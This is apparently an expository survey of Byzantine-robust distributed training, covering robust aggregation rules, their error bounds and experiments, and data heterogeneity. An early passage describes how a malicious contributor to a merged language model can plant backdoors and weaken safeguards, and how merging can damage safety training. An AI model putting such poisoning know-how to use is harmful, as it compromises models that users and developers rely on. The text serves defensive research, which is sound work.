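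Something similar may happen with large language models. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and merged up to 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. One of the methods, TIES-Merging, works like a vote on each parameter: it adds up the upward and downward changes separately, picks the direction with the larger total, and averages only the changes in that direction. Models merged this way scored about the same as the original ones, probably in part because the study used a low scaling factor of 0.1 for this method. Simply adding up all the changes was the only method that reliably improved scores, generally by less than 1%.

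TIES-Merging isn't a robust vote either, because larger changes count for more. A malicious worker that sends one huge change can decide the direction and then dominate the average.

### Malicious contributors to a merged model

Merging is already used in commercial language models such as *Command A*, whose 2025 report describes merging specialist models built by separate teams, as well as models from training runs that differ only in their random seed. When the contributors are strangers, the shared starting point also helps an attacker, because a malicious model fine-tuned from it can lie in the same low-loss region as the honest ones.

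Such a model may contain a *backdoor*, a harmful response that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) notes that this is hard to detect because the model behaves as expected on ordinary inputs. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied merges of large language models in which one malicious contributor didn't know how the others' models would be combined. In tests with six merging algorithms and more than 170 merged models, that contributor could introduce backdoors and weaken safeguards. Existing defences either missed the attack or made the merged model much less useful.

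These algorithms are meant to combine skills, and most merging methods do not limit what one contributor can change. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a median or Krum would perform, but it shows that a shared starting point alone offers no protection.

A low barrier can't rule out this kind of harm, since it measures only the loss on the chosen test data. *AlignMerge* (2025) reports that standard merging can preserve a language model's loss while damaging its safety training, even without an attacker.

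### Which honest models form one cluster

The argument from multiple minima applies fully to deep networks that workers train from scratch, but it is much weaker when they fine-tune a common model, because honest workers then rarely leave the loss basin where they started.

| How the honest workers trained | Do their models form one cluster? |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned one pretrained model on similar data, with moderate learning rates | Usually |
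| Finished copies of one partly trained model on the same data | Yes in the image classifiers tested, if they shared enough early training |
| Started from the same random parameters | Only on the easiest task tested |
| Started from different parameters, with very wide layers and alignment | Often for two models, with little evidence for larger groups |
| Started from different parameters, with layers of ordinary width and alignment | Not reliably |
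| Started from different parameters, without alignment | Not in deep networks |

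## Aggregating gradients at a shared point instead of finished models

Honest models drift apart because each worker trains alone for thousands of steps. If the server instead collects a gradient from every worker after each step, the models have no time to drift apart. All honest workers with data from the same source then estimate the same vector, the gradient at the current parameters, even if the loss has many minima.

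### One slope to estimate

Suppose five workers train on the W-shaped loss (w² − 1)², and the server has sent them all w = 0.5. The slope there is 4w(w² − 1) = −1.5. Three honest workers see slightly different examples and report −1.4, −1.5 and −1.6, while two Byzantine workers report 10. With a step size of 0.1, the plain average of 3.1 would move w to 0.19, towards the hump at 0, while the median of −1.4 would move it to 0.64, towards the minimum at 1.

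The server sends out 0.64 and the workers start again from there. If the attackers keep the median 0.1 above the true slope at every step, w moves to about 0.78, then 0.89, and settles near 0.987, where the true slope of −0.1 cancels the error and the loss is below 0.001. The minimum at −1 doesn't affect the result because no honest worker goes near it.

When workers send finished models, an honest model typically lies within V/(μ√m) of the minimiser, where V is the typical error of a single-example gradient, m is the number of examples per worker and μ measures how sharply the loss curves. When they instead send gradients computed at a shared point, an honest gradient typically lies within V/√m of the true gradient. This distance does not depend on μ, so honest gradients cluster just as tightly when the loss is flat or non-convex.

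Aggregating gradients also requires less data per worker. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) points out that combining finished models works only if each worker has far more examples than there are parameters, since otherwise no worker can produce even a rough model. A worker with few examples can still send a noisy but useful gradient.

### Four ways to combine the gradients

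The coordinate-wise median and Krum work on gradients just as they do on models. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues present Krum in *Brief Announcement* as the first aggregation rule proven to make distributed SGD tolerate Byzantine workers.

The *trimmed mean* sorts the workers' values in each coordinate, discards the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the rest. It uses more of the honest data than the median, but the server must know an upper limit on f. Yin and colleagues note that the median doesn't need this limit. The median also tolerates gradients with more frequent extreme values, since their proof for it requires only that the noise not be too lopsided.

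If at least a fraction 1 − a of the gradients lie within a distance r of the true gradient, where a is below one half, the geometric median lies within

$$\frac{2(1-a)}{1-2a}\,r$$

of it. This is 3r when a quarter of the gradients are bad and 11r when 45% are. No formula gives the geometric median directly, so the server has to approximate it.

Chen, Su and Xu reduce the noise by dividing the workers into k batches and averaging the gradients within each. The server then takes the geometric median of the k averages. A single Byzantine worker can ruin its batch's average, so k must be greater than 2f. With 12 workers and f = 2, the server could form six batches of two, at least four of which would be entirely honest. The set of Byzantine workers can change from round to round. The guarantee covers only strongly convex losses, for which the error is at most about √f times what it would be without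 attackers.

To compare the rules, suppose five honest workers report −1.4, −1.48, −1.5, −1.53 and −1.6, and two Byzantine workers report 10. The honest average is about −1.50. The last column of the table gives the bound that Farhadkhani and colleagues prove on the distance between a rule's output and the honest average, for a large model with 25 workers and f = 5. The bound is again a multiple of the largest distance between two honest messages.

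| Rule | Output in the example | Byzantine workers tolerated | Error bound for 25 workers, f = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | −1.53 | n > 2f + 2 (f < n/2 for a variant) | 2.2 (variant) |
| Coordinate-wise median | −1.48 | f < n/2 | 5.6 |
| Trimmed mean | −1.46 | f < n/2 | 2.2 |
| Geometric median | −1.48 | f < n/2, or f < k/2 with k batches | 2.0 (without batches) |

No rule can have a bound below f/(n − f), which is 0.25 here. Averaging the most compact group of n − f gradients comes closest, at 0.5, but finding that group is impractical when there are many workers.

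### Why the gradient becomes small

Yin and colleagues prove that gradient descent with the coordinate-wise median reaches a point where the gradient is small, even if the loss is non-convex. The main step of the argument is short. Suppose the loss is *smooth*, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Then

$$F(w_{t+1}) \le F(w_t) + \langle \nabla F(w_t), w_{t+1}-w_t\rangle + \frac{L}{2}\|w_{t+1}-w_t\|^2$$

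Let g be the vector the server computes, and let the step size be 1/L, so that w_{t+1} = w_t − g/L. Substituting this and rearranging gives

$$F(w_{t+1}) \le F(w_t) - \frac{\|\nabla F(w_t)\|^2 - \|g-\nabla F(w_t)\|^2}{2L}$$

If the server's error ‖g − ∇F(w_t)‖ is never more than Δ, then every step taken where the gradient is longer than √2Δ lowers the loss by at least Δ²/(2L). The loss can't fall below its lowest value F\*, so within

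$$T = \frac{2L\,(F(w_0)-F^*)}{\Delta^2}$$

steps the server must reach a point where the gradient is no longer than √2Δ. For example, if L is 10, the starting loss is 1 above the minimum and Δ is 0.1, this takes at most 2,000 steps.

This argument does not require convexity, but its result is weaker than for a convex loss, because the top of the hump on the W-shaped curve also satisfies it. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that their method could in theory get stuck at a saddle point.

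The argument holds for any aggregation rule whose error is bounded. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) builds on this by treating Byzantine training as ordinary optimisation with inexact gradients. Methods from that older field, including ways to speed up gradient descent, can then be applied without a separate proof for each aggregation rule.

For the median, Yin and colleagues show that Δ is of order

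$$V\left(\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt m} + \sqrt{\frac{d\log(nm)}{nm}} + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

up to constants and some terms inside the logarithm, where α = f/n. The terms have the same origins as in the one-round median: the attackers, sampling error and lopsided noise.

However, the theorem requires the number of workers n to be more than four times the number of parameters d, multiplied by a logarithm. A digit classifier with 7,850 parameters would need well over 31,400 workers. The corresponding theorem for the trimmed mean drops this condition, but its error bound grows in proportion to d. Neither theorem is therefore of much use for a network with millions of parameters, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their dependence on d may not be the best possible.

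The median worked in practice with far fewer workers. Yin and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 40 workers, two of which had mislabelled data (every 0 labelled as 9, every 1 as 8, and so on). The attack lowered test accuracy with the plain average from 88.0% to 76.8%. Under the same attack, the median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%. The loss was convex, and the attack was mild because the two workers didn't adapt their messages to those of the others.

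### A majority vote on signs

The server can also take a literal majority vote if each worker sends only the sign of each gradient entry. The server counts the plus and minus signs for each parameter, and all workers move that parameter a fixed distance in the direction opposite to the majority sign. In the first example, the signs are −, −, −, + and +, so the majority is negative and w increases.

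Voting over finished models failed partly because Byzantine workers could invent new options. A vote on the sign of a slope has only two options, so if all honest workers agree, the vote tolerates any number of Byzantine workers f below n/2. But honest workers often disagree, because many of them get the sign wrong when the slope is small compared with the noise.

Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant*, prove that the method converges if fewer than half the workers are adversarial. Over K steps, with K examples per worker in each step,

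$$\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb E\|\nabla F(w_k)\|_1\right)^2 \le \frac{4}{K}\left(\frac{1}{1-2\alpha}\cdot\frac{\|\sigma\|_1}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\|L\|_1\,(F(w_0)-F^*)}\right)^2$$

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, and the vectors σ and L give the noise and smoothness for each parameter. The factor 1/(1 − 2α) is 2 when 25% of the workers are adversarial, 5 at 40% and 50 at 49%. The batches are so large that a run of 1,000 steps uses a million examples per worker.

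The adversary in this theorem is much weaker than a Byzantine worker. It computes an honest gradient and may multiply each entry by any number, but it must choose those numbers before seeing the gradient. It can flip or randomise the signs of its gradient or rescale the entries, but it can't use what the other workers sent.

This restriction matters when the slope is small. Suppose 80 honest workers each have a 55% chance of getting a sign right, so about 44 do. If 20 adversaries flip their own noisy signs, about 9 of them will vote correctly by accident, and the correct sign usually wins with about 53 of the 100 votes. If the adversaries know the true sign and always vote against it, the correct sign gets about 44 votes and usually loses. To win on average against such adversaries, honest workers would have to be right more than 62.5% of the time.

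The theorem also assumes that gradient noise is symmetric and has a single peak. Bernstein and colleagues show how the vote can fail without this assumption, using a gradient entry that is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. Its average is 4.1, but its sign is negative 90% of the time, so the vote moves the parameter in the wrong direction even if every worker is honest. Adding more workers makes the wrong sign win more reliably.

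Larger batches solve the problem in this example. If each worker averages 100 draws before taking the sign, the sign is right about 99.97% of the time. Bernstein and colleagues measured the noise for three randomly chosen weights of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with batches of 128 images, and found that each distribution was close to symmetric with one peak. That supports the assumption for similar image classifiers trained on shared data. Workers with different data can recreate the problem, for example if two honest gradients are −1 and a third is 10.

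In the largest robustness test of the sign vote, seven machines trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet while up to three of them sent inverted signs. The network still learned with three adversaries, but training was slightly unstable until the researchers lowered the learning rate. With honest workers, the method cut communication by a factor of 32 and total training time by about 25%, but accuracy was slightly lower. The researchers also compared it with Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that can tolerate at most two adversaries among seven workers. Multi-Krum failed completely with more than two, while the sign vote's accuracy declined gradually.

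### Protecting a close vote by repeating work

When honest workers' gradient signs split almost evenly, a few false votes can reverse the result. *Election Coding for Distributed Learning* (Sohn, Han and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by assigning each part of the data to several workers. Each worker computes the gradient signs for its parts and sends only the majority sign, and the server takes a majority vote over the workers.

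Their exact version always returns the sign that a vote over the parts would give without attackers. With five workers, five parts of the data and one Byzantine worker, the assignment is:

- Worker 1 computes part 1.
- Worker 2 computes parts 2, 3 and 4.
- Workers 3, 4 and 5 each compute all five parts.

Suppose the parts' signs split three to two. Workers 3, 4 and 5 see every part, so they find the correct majority. Worker 1 is wrong only if part 1 has the minority sign, and worker 2 is wrong only if two of its parts have it. Only two parts have the minority sign, so workers 1 and 2 can't both be wrong. So at least four of the five votes are correct if everyone is honest, and at least three are still correct if one worker votes falsely.

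This requires each worker to compute 3.8 parts on average instead of one. With 15 workers, three of them Byzantine, the average rises to 10.2 parts. DRACO would need only seven copies of each gradient in that setting, but its workers send full-precision gradients, while workers in this scheme send one bit per parameter.

A version that requires less computation assigns parts to workers at random. Sohn and colleagues prove that as the number of workers grows, the probability of a wrong sign goes to zero for any Byzantine share below one half. The proof still relies on workers repeating much of each other's computation. In an example with 40 workers, 20% of them Byzantine, each worker computes about 24 of the 40 parts by their formula to keep the probability of error below 1%.

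In experiments, far less repetition was enough. Sohn and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with nine workers, three of which sent reversed signs. With an average of two parts per worker, the random version reached 88% accuracy in 609 minutes. The plain sign vote took 750 minutes to reach 79% and never reached 88%. Sohn and colleagues assume that attackers corrupt messages in transit rather than the workers themselves, but the server would receive the same false bits either way.

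Election Coding doesn't fix the failure in the example with values of 50 and −1. Its exact version reproduces the result of an honest sign vote, including any mistakes, and the proof for its random version again assumes symmetric noise with a single peak. Election Coding also requires a server that can give the same data to several workers.

### Small errors that add up

Medians and similar rules limit how far attackers can shift a single step, but attackers can still shift every step in the same direction. Suppose honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1, and the true slope is −0.1. If 10 of 100 workers are Byzantine, they can push the median up by about 0.14, so the server's estimate is about 0.04 on average and the parameter tends to move the wrong way. They can do this at every step without sending unusual values. They could each send a value half a standard deviation above the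 mean, and about 31% of honest values would be even higher.

A server can notice a small, consistent bias only by tracking each worker's errors across many steps. Honest errors go in both directions and mostly cancel, so an honest worker's average error over 100 steps is typically about 0.1. A worker that is 0.5 too high at every step still has an average error of 0.5, which is five standard deviations from zero.

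Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that methods with no memory of earlier steps can fail to converge under attacks coordinated over time. The result applies to *permutation-invariant* methods, whose output stays the same if workers swap gradients in any round. These include SGD with Krum, the median or the trimmed mean. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) cautions that this result doesn't mean every memoryless method fails on every problem.

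It is also compatible with the guarantee of Yin and colleagues, which is only that the gradient shrinks to about Δ. In their algorithm, Δ is small because each worker uses all its data at every step. If a worker with 10,000 examples uses only 25 of them per step, as in ordinary SGD, its gradient is 20 times as noisy, and attackers can distort the aggregate gradient about 20 times as much. Taking more steps doesn't reduce this distortion.

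### Momentum as a memory

Karimireddy and colleagues propose that each worker send a running average of its gradients, called *momentum*, instead of the latest gradient:

$$m_t^{(i)} = \beta\, m_{t-1}^{(i)} + (1-\beta)\, g_t^{(i)}$$

With β = 0.99, this averages over roughly the last 100 steps. If the parameters barely change during that time, the standard deviation of the noise falls by a factor of √((1 + β)/(1 − β)), or about 14. In the earlier example, the ten attackers could then shift the median by only about 0.01, and a true slope of −0.1 would still move the parameter in the right direction.

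The workers have to apply momentum to their gradients before the server combines their messages. If the server applied momentum to its own output instead, the attackers' shift wouldn't average out, because it always points the same way.

Momentum has a drawback, because it includes older gradients computed at parameters the server has since updated. In their proof, Farhadkhani and colleagues separate two effects of a larger β, which brings the honest workers' momentums closer together but moves their average further from the current gradient. With a small step size the parameters change slowly, so β can be close to 1.

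For a suitable choice of both, they prove that the expected squared length of the gradient is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n-f}+\lambda^2(n-f)\right)}$$

after T steps. Here σ² is the variance of the gradient noise and λ is the error bound from the last column of the table. The guarantee is for parameters chosen at random from one of the T steps. It holds for any f below n/2, for non-convex losses, and for all the rules in the table, with the variant of Krum. As T grows, the bound goes to zero, so attackers can slow training down but can't stop the gradient from shrinking.

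This improves on earlier results in two ways. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that many earlier proofs, including the one for Krum, assumed that gradient noise vanishes during training, which is often untrue. The proof by Karimireddy and colleagues avoids that assumption and applies to any aggregation rule that meets their definition of robustness. They also introduced *centered clipping*, which limits how far each message can differ from the previous combined momentum, but for this rule the proof covers only Byzantine shares below 1/9.7, or about 10%.

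The new bound can be very loose. For 25 workers and f = 5, it implies that the median may need about 125 times as many steps as averaging the most compact group. The bound also gets worse for the median, the geometric median and Krum as more honest workers join, because it treats them as rules that don't average. Yin and colleagues show that the median's error can shrink as workers join, if the noise isn't too skewed.

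The rules differed much less in the experiments. Farhadkhani and colleagues trained image classifiers under four kinds of attack, with 15 workers for MNIST and 25 for CIFAR-10. In the main results, five workers were Byzantine. With momentum (β = 0.99), all the robust rules they tested reached about the same accuracy as training without an attack. Without momentum, some attacks seriously reduced accuracy, including "a little is enough", which hides a consistent shift within the noise of the honest workers' gradients.

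Momentum alone wasn't enough. On CIFAR-10, a rule that lacks the error bound did equally badly with and without momentum. For centered clipping, momentum with β = 0.99 helped against the "a little is enough" attack but made the rule much worse when Byzantine workers trained on false labels. Centered clipping did better with β = 0.9.

Memory can also help attackers. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) shows that attackers can choose messages that get past centered clipping, because the server broadcasts the combined momentum that clipping uses as its reference point. The paper proposes an improved version that withstands this attack. The median and the trimmed mean don't have a predictable reference point of this kind.

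### Broader guarantees since 2025

Recent work extends the momentum approach to methods used to train large models. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) applies momentum twice and proves convergence on non-convex losses when workers compress their messages. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* covers Muon, an optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole rather than entry by entry. The paper's guarantees for non-convex losses apply when the server robustly combines the workers' momentums before making that update.

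Other work combines robustness with *differential privacy*, which limits what anyone can learn about an individual from the results of training. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if changing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small amount δ. Smaller ε and δ give more privacy. Methods usually achieve differential privacy by limiting the length of each update and adding random noise.

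Privacy and Byzantine robustness conflict because privacy noise spreads out the honest messages, which makes false ones harder to detect. Earlier proofs for methods that combine the two also tended to assume that gradients never exceed a fixed length, which is false even for the parabola w², whose slope grows without limit.

*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) removes that assumption. Workers add the noise themselves, so they don't have to trust the server with their exact updates. Each worker keeps a running estimate of its momentum and sends only a shortened, noisy correction to it. The server smooths these corrections over time, then combines them using a robust rule. The proof needs only a smooth loss and gradient noise without very frequent extreme values.

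Their bound on the average squared gradient for non-convex losses depends on the quantity

$$R = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n-f}} + \frac{\sqrt{c\,\alpha\, d}}{\varepsilon} + \sqrt{c\,\alpha}$$

where c depends on the aggregation rule. The first term is the cost of privacy, the last is the cost of Byzantine workers, and the middle one arises only when both are present. With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, and c of at least 1, the middle term is at least three times the first. Adding more honest workers averages out the privacy noise in the first term, but the middle term doesn't shrink unless the Byzantine share does. Both terms also grow with √d, so the guarantee is weak for large models. The experiments used small networks on MNIST with 20 honest workers, where the method matched or beat two alternatives.

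If workers can trust the server to add the noise, the combination costs less. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, study this case with a stronger form of privacy that protects all of a worker's data instead of one example. They prove that, for any method, the expected squared gradient in the worst case is at least of order

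$$\alpha\, G^2 + (1+\alpha)\,\frac{d\,G^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 (n-f)^2}$$

where G measures how much the honest workers' gradients differ because of their data. Apart from the loss of f workers' data, Byzantine workers raise the privacy term by a factor of at most 1.5.

The algorithm combines worker momentum with a trimmed mean. Before trimming, the server mixes each message with the last noisy result it published. This limits how much any one worker can change the new result, so the server can add less noise. Without this mixing, the bound for non-convex losses grows with the number of training steps. The full algorithm matches the lower bound for strongly convex losses, up to a factor that depends on the curvature. A gap remains for non-convex losses, and the proof assumes that gradients have a maximum length.

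The trimmed mean suits this purpose because no single honest worker has much influence on it. With 1,000 workers, 250 of them Byzantine, changing one honest worker's data can shift the trimmed mean at most 2.24 times as far as it could shift a plain average. Xiang and colleagues tested this combination on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with each worker holding only two of the ten classes. Of the robust rules they tried within their algorithm, only the trimmed mean and centered clipping reached useful accuracy with privacy noise, and the trimmed mean did best.

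## Workers with different data and long local training

Combining gradients at a shared point works well when all honest workers estimate the same vector, but workers whose data come from different sources estimate different vectors. For example, two phones whose owners write in different languages compute different gradients for the same model, and collecting more text on each phone does not remove the difference.

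### An unusual honest worker looks like an attacker

Suppose ten workers, up to two of them Byzantine, report slopes of the form w − a, the slope of the loss (w − a)²/2, which is lowest at w = a. Eight workers have a = 0 and two have a = 10. If the two with a = 10 are Byzantine, the average loss of the honest workers is lowest at w = 0. But the Byzantine workers could instead be two of the eight, which leaves six honest workers with a = 0 and two with a = 10. The average loss of the honest workers is then lowest at w = 2.5.

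The server receives the same messages in both cases, so any answer is wrong by at least 1.25 in one of them. Exact recovery requires 2f-redundancy, which the workers' losses lack. Momentum doesn't help, because it averages out noise that changes from step to step, while the differences between workers' losses stay the same.

How large the unavoidable error is depends on how much honest gradients differ. Let F_H be the average loss of the n − f honest workers. The usual measure, *G-dissimilarity*, requires that for every w

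$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|\nabla F_i(w)-\nabla F_H(w)\|^2 \le G^2$$

In the second case of the example, G² is 18.75. *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (Data and Diggavi, 2020) applies the limit to each worker separately instead of to the average, which would raise G² to 56.25.

For many simple problems no finite G exists. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning: Tight Error Bounds and Breakdown Point under Data Heterogeneity*, give an example from linear regression in which one worker has the loss w²/2 and the other has a constant loss. Their gradients are w and 0, so the left side of the condition is w²/4, which grows without limit. The paper therefore uses *(G, B)-dissimilarity*, which lets the differences grow with the average gradient:

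$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|\nabla F_i(w)-\nabla F_H(w)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla F_H(w)\|^2$$

The average gradient in the regression example is w/2, so G = 0 and B = 1 are enough.

### A breakdown point below one half

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues prove that under (G, B)-dissimilarity no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

Below that fraction, every algorithm can still end with an excess loss of order

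$$\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$$

This holds even for smooth, strongly convex losses, so heterogeneity alone can keep a server from finding the minimum even when there is only one. The table gives the factor multiplying G² for 100 workers, omitting a constant.

| Byzantine workers out of 100 | B² = 0 | B² = 1 | B² = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 19 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 3.0 | no guarantee |
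| 45 | 4.5 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The proof uses quadratic losses that differ in both steepness and the position of their minima. In an example with three workers, one of them Byzantine, two report the very flat loss 0.00005w² and the third reports the steeper loss 0.005(w − 2000)². If the third worker is Byzantine, the right answer is 0. If one of the other two is Byzantine, the right answer is about 1,980, because the steeper loss dominates the honest average. Both cases satisfy the condition with G = 1 and B = 1, yet any answer has an excess loss of at least about 150 in one of them. Dividing both coefficients by ten and moving the far minimum to 20,000 leaves G and B unchanged but raises this minimum excess loss to about 1,500. One Byzantine worker in three is the breakdown point for B = 1, so repeating this rescaling can make the excess loss arbitrarily large.

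For convex local losses, the paper also shows that B² never needs to exceed 2L/μ − 1, where L is the sharpest curvature of any honest loss and μ measures how sharply the average loss curves. If L is 100 times μ, this gives B² = 199, and there is no guarantee once more than one worker in 201 is Byzantine. The formula can overestimate B², as in the regression example with two workers, where it gives 3 although 1 is enough.

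Robust training can also do better in practice than in the worst case. In one linear regression test, seven honest workers each held a single, different data point and three other workers were Byzantine, but robust gradient descent succeeded under four standard attacks.

### Mixing each message with its neighbours

The lower bound says how well a server could do, but the common aggregation rules don't all come close. *Fixing by Mixing* measures a rule by its *robustness coefficient* κ. For every group S of n − f messages with average x̄_S, the rule's output R must satisfy

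$$\|R-\bar x_S\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2$$

Under G-dissimilarity, robust gradient descent reaches a point where the squared gradient norm is at most 4κG² plus a term that vanishes as the number of steps grows. No algorithm can guarantee a bound below order (f/n)G², so κ should shrink in proportion to f/n.

When workers have different data, the median and Krum can give the wrong result even without an attacker. For example, if ten honest workers send eight zeros and two tens, the median is 0, but the correct average is 2.

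*Nearest-neighbour mixing* corrects this before the server aggregates. The server replaces each message with the average of the n − f messages closest to it, counting the message itself, and then applies an ordinary robust rule to the n averages. Suppose four honest workers send 0, 0, 0 and 8, with an average of 2, and a Byzantine worker sends −10. Each honest message's four nearest neighbours are the honest ones, so each becomes 2, while the Byzantine message becomes −2.5. The median of the mixed messages is 2, which equals the honest average, whereas the median without mixing would be 0.

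An attacker can exploit the same step by sending a value closer to the honest ones. If it sends −6, each of the three zeros is averaged with −6 instead of the honest 8 and becomes −1.5. The median is then also −1.5, which is worse than the 0 that the plain median would give.

*Fixing by Mixing* proves that mixing changes a coefficient of κ to at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$$

The table applies this to 100 workers, using the known upper bounds on κ listed in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025).

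| Rule | f = 1 | f = 1, with mixing | f = 10 | f = 10, with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 4.1 | 0.41 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Krum | 6.1 | 0.57 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 1.6 |
| Lowest possible | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

With one attacker, mixing improves the guarantees for the median and Krum about tenfold. With ten attackers, it improves none of the guarantees, but these are upper bounds, so actual performance may be better.

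The server also has to guess f, the number of attackers. Chen, Zhang and Huang prove that guessing too low can make the error arbitrarily large. For example, a trimmed mean that discards one value at each end will still include the second of two huge values. Guessing too high reduces accuracy. If the server prepares for f̂ attackers and f are present, the best possible κ is of order f̂/(n − f − f̂). With 100 workers and 10 attackers, this ratio is 0.13 for a correct guess and 1.2 for a guess of 49.

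### Bucketing, and a comparison of the two methods

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed a simpler method, *bucketing*. The server randomly shuffles the messages and averages them in small buckets before applying a robust rule, much like the batch method of Chen, Su and Xu. With buckets of two, f attackers can corrupt f of the n/2 averages, so a rule that withstands nearly half the messages being false withstands only a quarter after bucketing.

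With 20 workers and five attackers, the attackers land in five different buckets about 52% of the time, which corrupts half of the ten averages. Over a long run this happens hundreds of times. For this reason, *Fixing by Mixing* argues against relying on a random partition, which reduces the spread of honest messages only on average.

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, tested both methods with 20 workers on MNIST. They assigned a fraction 1 − ρ of the images to workers at random and the rest in order of label, so at ρ = 1 each worker would hold only one or two kinds of digit. The attackers sent vectors proportional to the honest average but much longer.

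At ρ = 0.5, the aggregation rules with bucketing failed with more than four attackers, as expected from the arithmetic. Without bucketing, the same rules tolerated at least six. With nearest-neighbour mixing, they kept high accuracy even with nine, far beyond the point where the proven bound improves. With six attackers, mixing helped most rules up to about ρ = 0.6, but they failed above 0.8, where an honest message's nearest neighbours often included Byzantine ones.

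### Ignoring distant messages completely

Wang and colleagues propose a different remedy. Centered clipping shortens a distant message, but the message still pulls the result towards itself. Their *truncated-quadratic* rule removes that pull. It looks for the vector v that minimises the sum of φ(‖x_i − v‖) over all messages, where

$$\phi(x)=\begin{cases}x^2/2 & \text{if } x\le\tau\\ \tau^2/2 & \text{if } x>\tau\end{cases}$$

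Beyond the threshold τ, φ is flat, so moving v towards a distant message gains nothing. In practice the server starts from some v and repeats the following update, ten times in the experiments:

$$v \leftarrow v+\frac1n\sum_{i:\ \|x_i-v\|\le\tau}(x_i-v)$$

In a small demonstration with ten honest points around (0, 0) and nine false ones around (10, 10), the clipping approach moved away from the honest average even when it started there. The truncated rule settled close to the honest average.

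The right τ depends on the spread of the honest messages, which the server has to estimate. For each coordinate, the server uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. This estimate can miss honest minorities. If eight workers send 0 and two send 10, the estimate is 0, and a threshold based on it may exclude the two workers who sent 10 even if they are honest.

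The experiments used 20 workers on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10, under six kinds of attack. The table shows each rule's accuracy, without mixing or bucketing, under the attack that lowered it most.

| Rule | MNIST, ρ = 0.5, f = 6 | MNIST, ρ = 0.7, f = 6 | CIFAR-10, ρ = 0.4, f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated quadratic | 93.4% | 92.1% | 68.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 86.8% | 9.2% | 51.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 75.4% | 10.3% | 46.8% |
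| Geometric median | 9.6% | 9.4% | 53.3% |
| Huber loss (equivalent to centered clipping) | 9.8% | 9.8% | 42.2% |

The advantage is mainly against attacks that use very long vectors. Against "a little is enough", which keeps its vectors within the spread of the honest ones, the Huber rule did slightly better on MNIST (95.1% against 93.4% with six attackers at ρ = 0.5). All six attacks come from earlier work, so none targets a point just inside the threshold.

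The theory doesn't explain the advantage, because Wang and colleagues prove the same bound on κ for their rule as for centered clipping, and this bound is higher than the trimmed mean's (about 14 against 8 when 30% of workers are Byzantine). Their guarantee holds for any Byzantine share below one half. This doesn't contradict the lower breakdown point, because they assume B = 0.

### How the differences change during training

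Suppose half the honest workers have data that follow a line with slope 1, and the other half have data that follow a line with slope 3. If the squared inputs average 1, the two groups' gradients at slope θ are 2(θ − 1) and 2(θ − 3). At θ = 10 the gradients are 18 and 14, so they point in the same direction. At θ = 2, the best compromise, they are 2 and −2. The gradients always differ by 4, but their average falls from 16 to 0. A false gradient that points the wrong way is therefore easy to spot early in training but can look like an honest one near the end.

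*On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) explains where G and B come from in such problems. Each honest worker has its own true parameters and draws s fresh examples in every round. In linear regression, G² is the average squared distance between the workers' true parameters, plus a label noise term that shrinks like 1/s. B² comes only from sampling error in the inputs and also shrinks like 1/s, up to logarithmic factors.

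The earlier convergence proof by Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues required κB² to be below 1, which can limit it to cases where only a tiny share of workers are attackers. Toso and colleagues replace this condition with a minimum number of examples per round. More examples do not remove the error caused by differences between workers' true parameters, which is multiplied by κ.

The result assumes that every honest worker's inputs have the same covariance, so all expected losses have the same curvature. This excludes the case that made B large, where some workers have steep losses and others have flat ones. For non-linear models, the number of examples required per round also grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which is impractical for large networks. Most workers reuse a fixed dataset, which the proofs don't cover.

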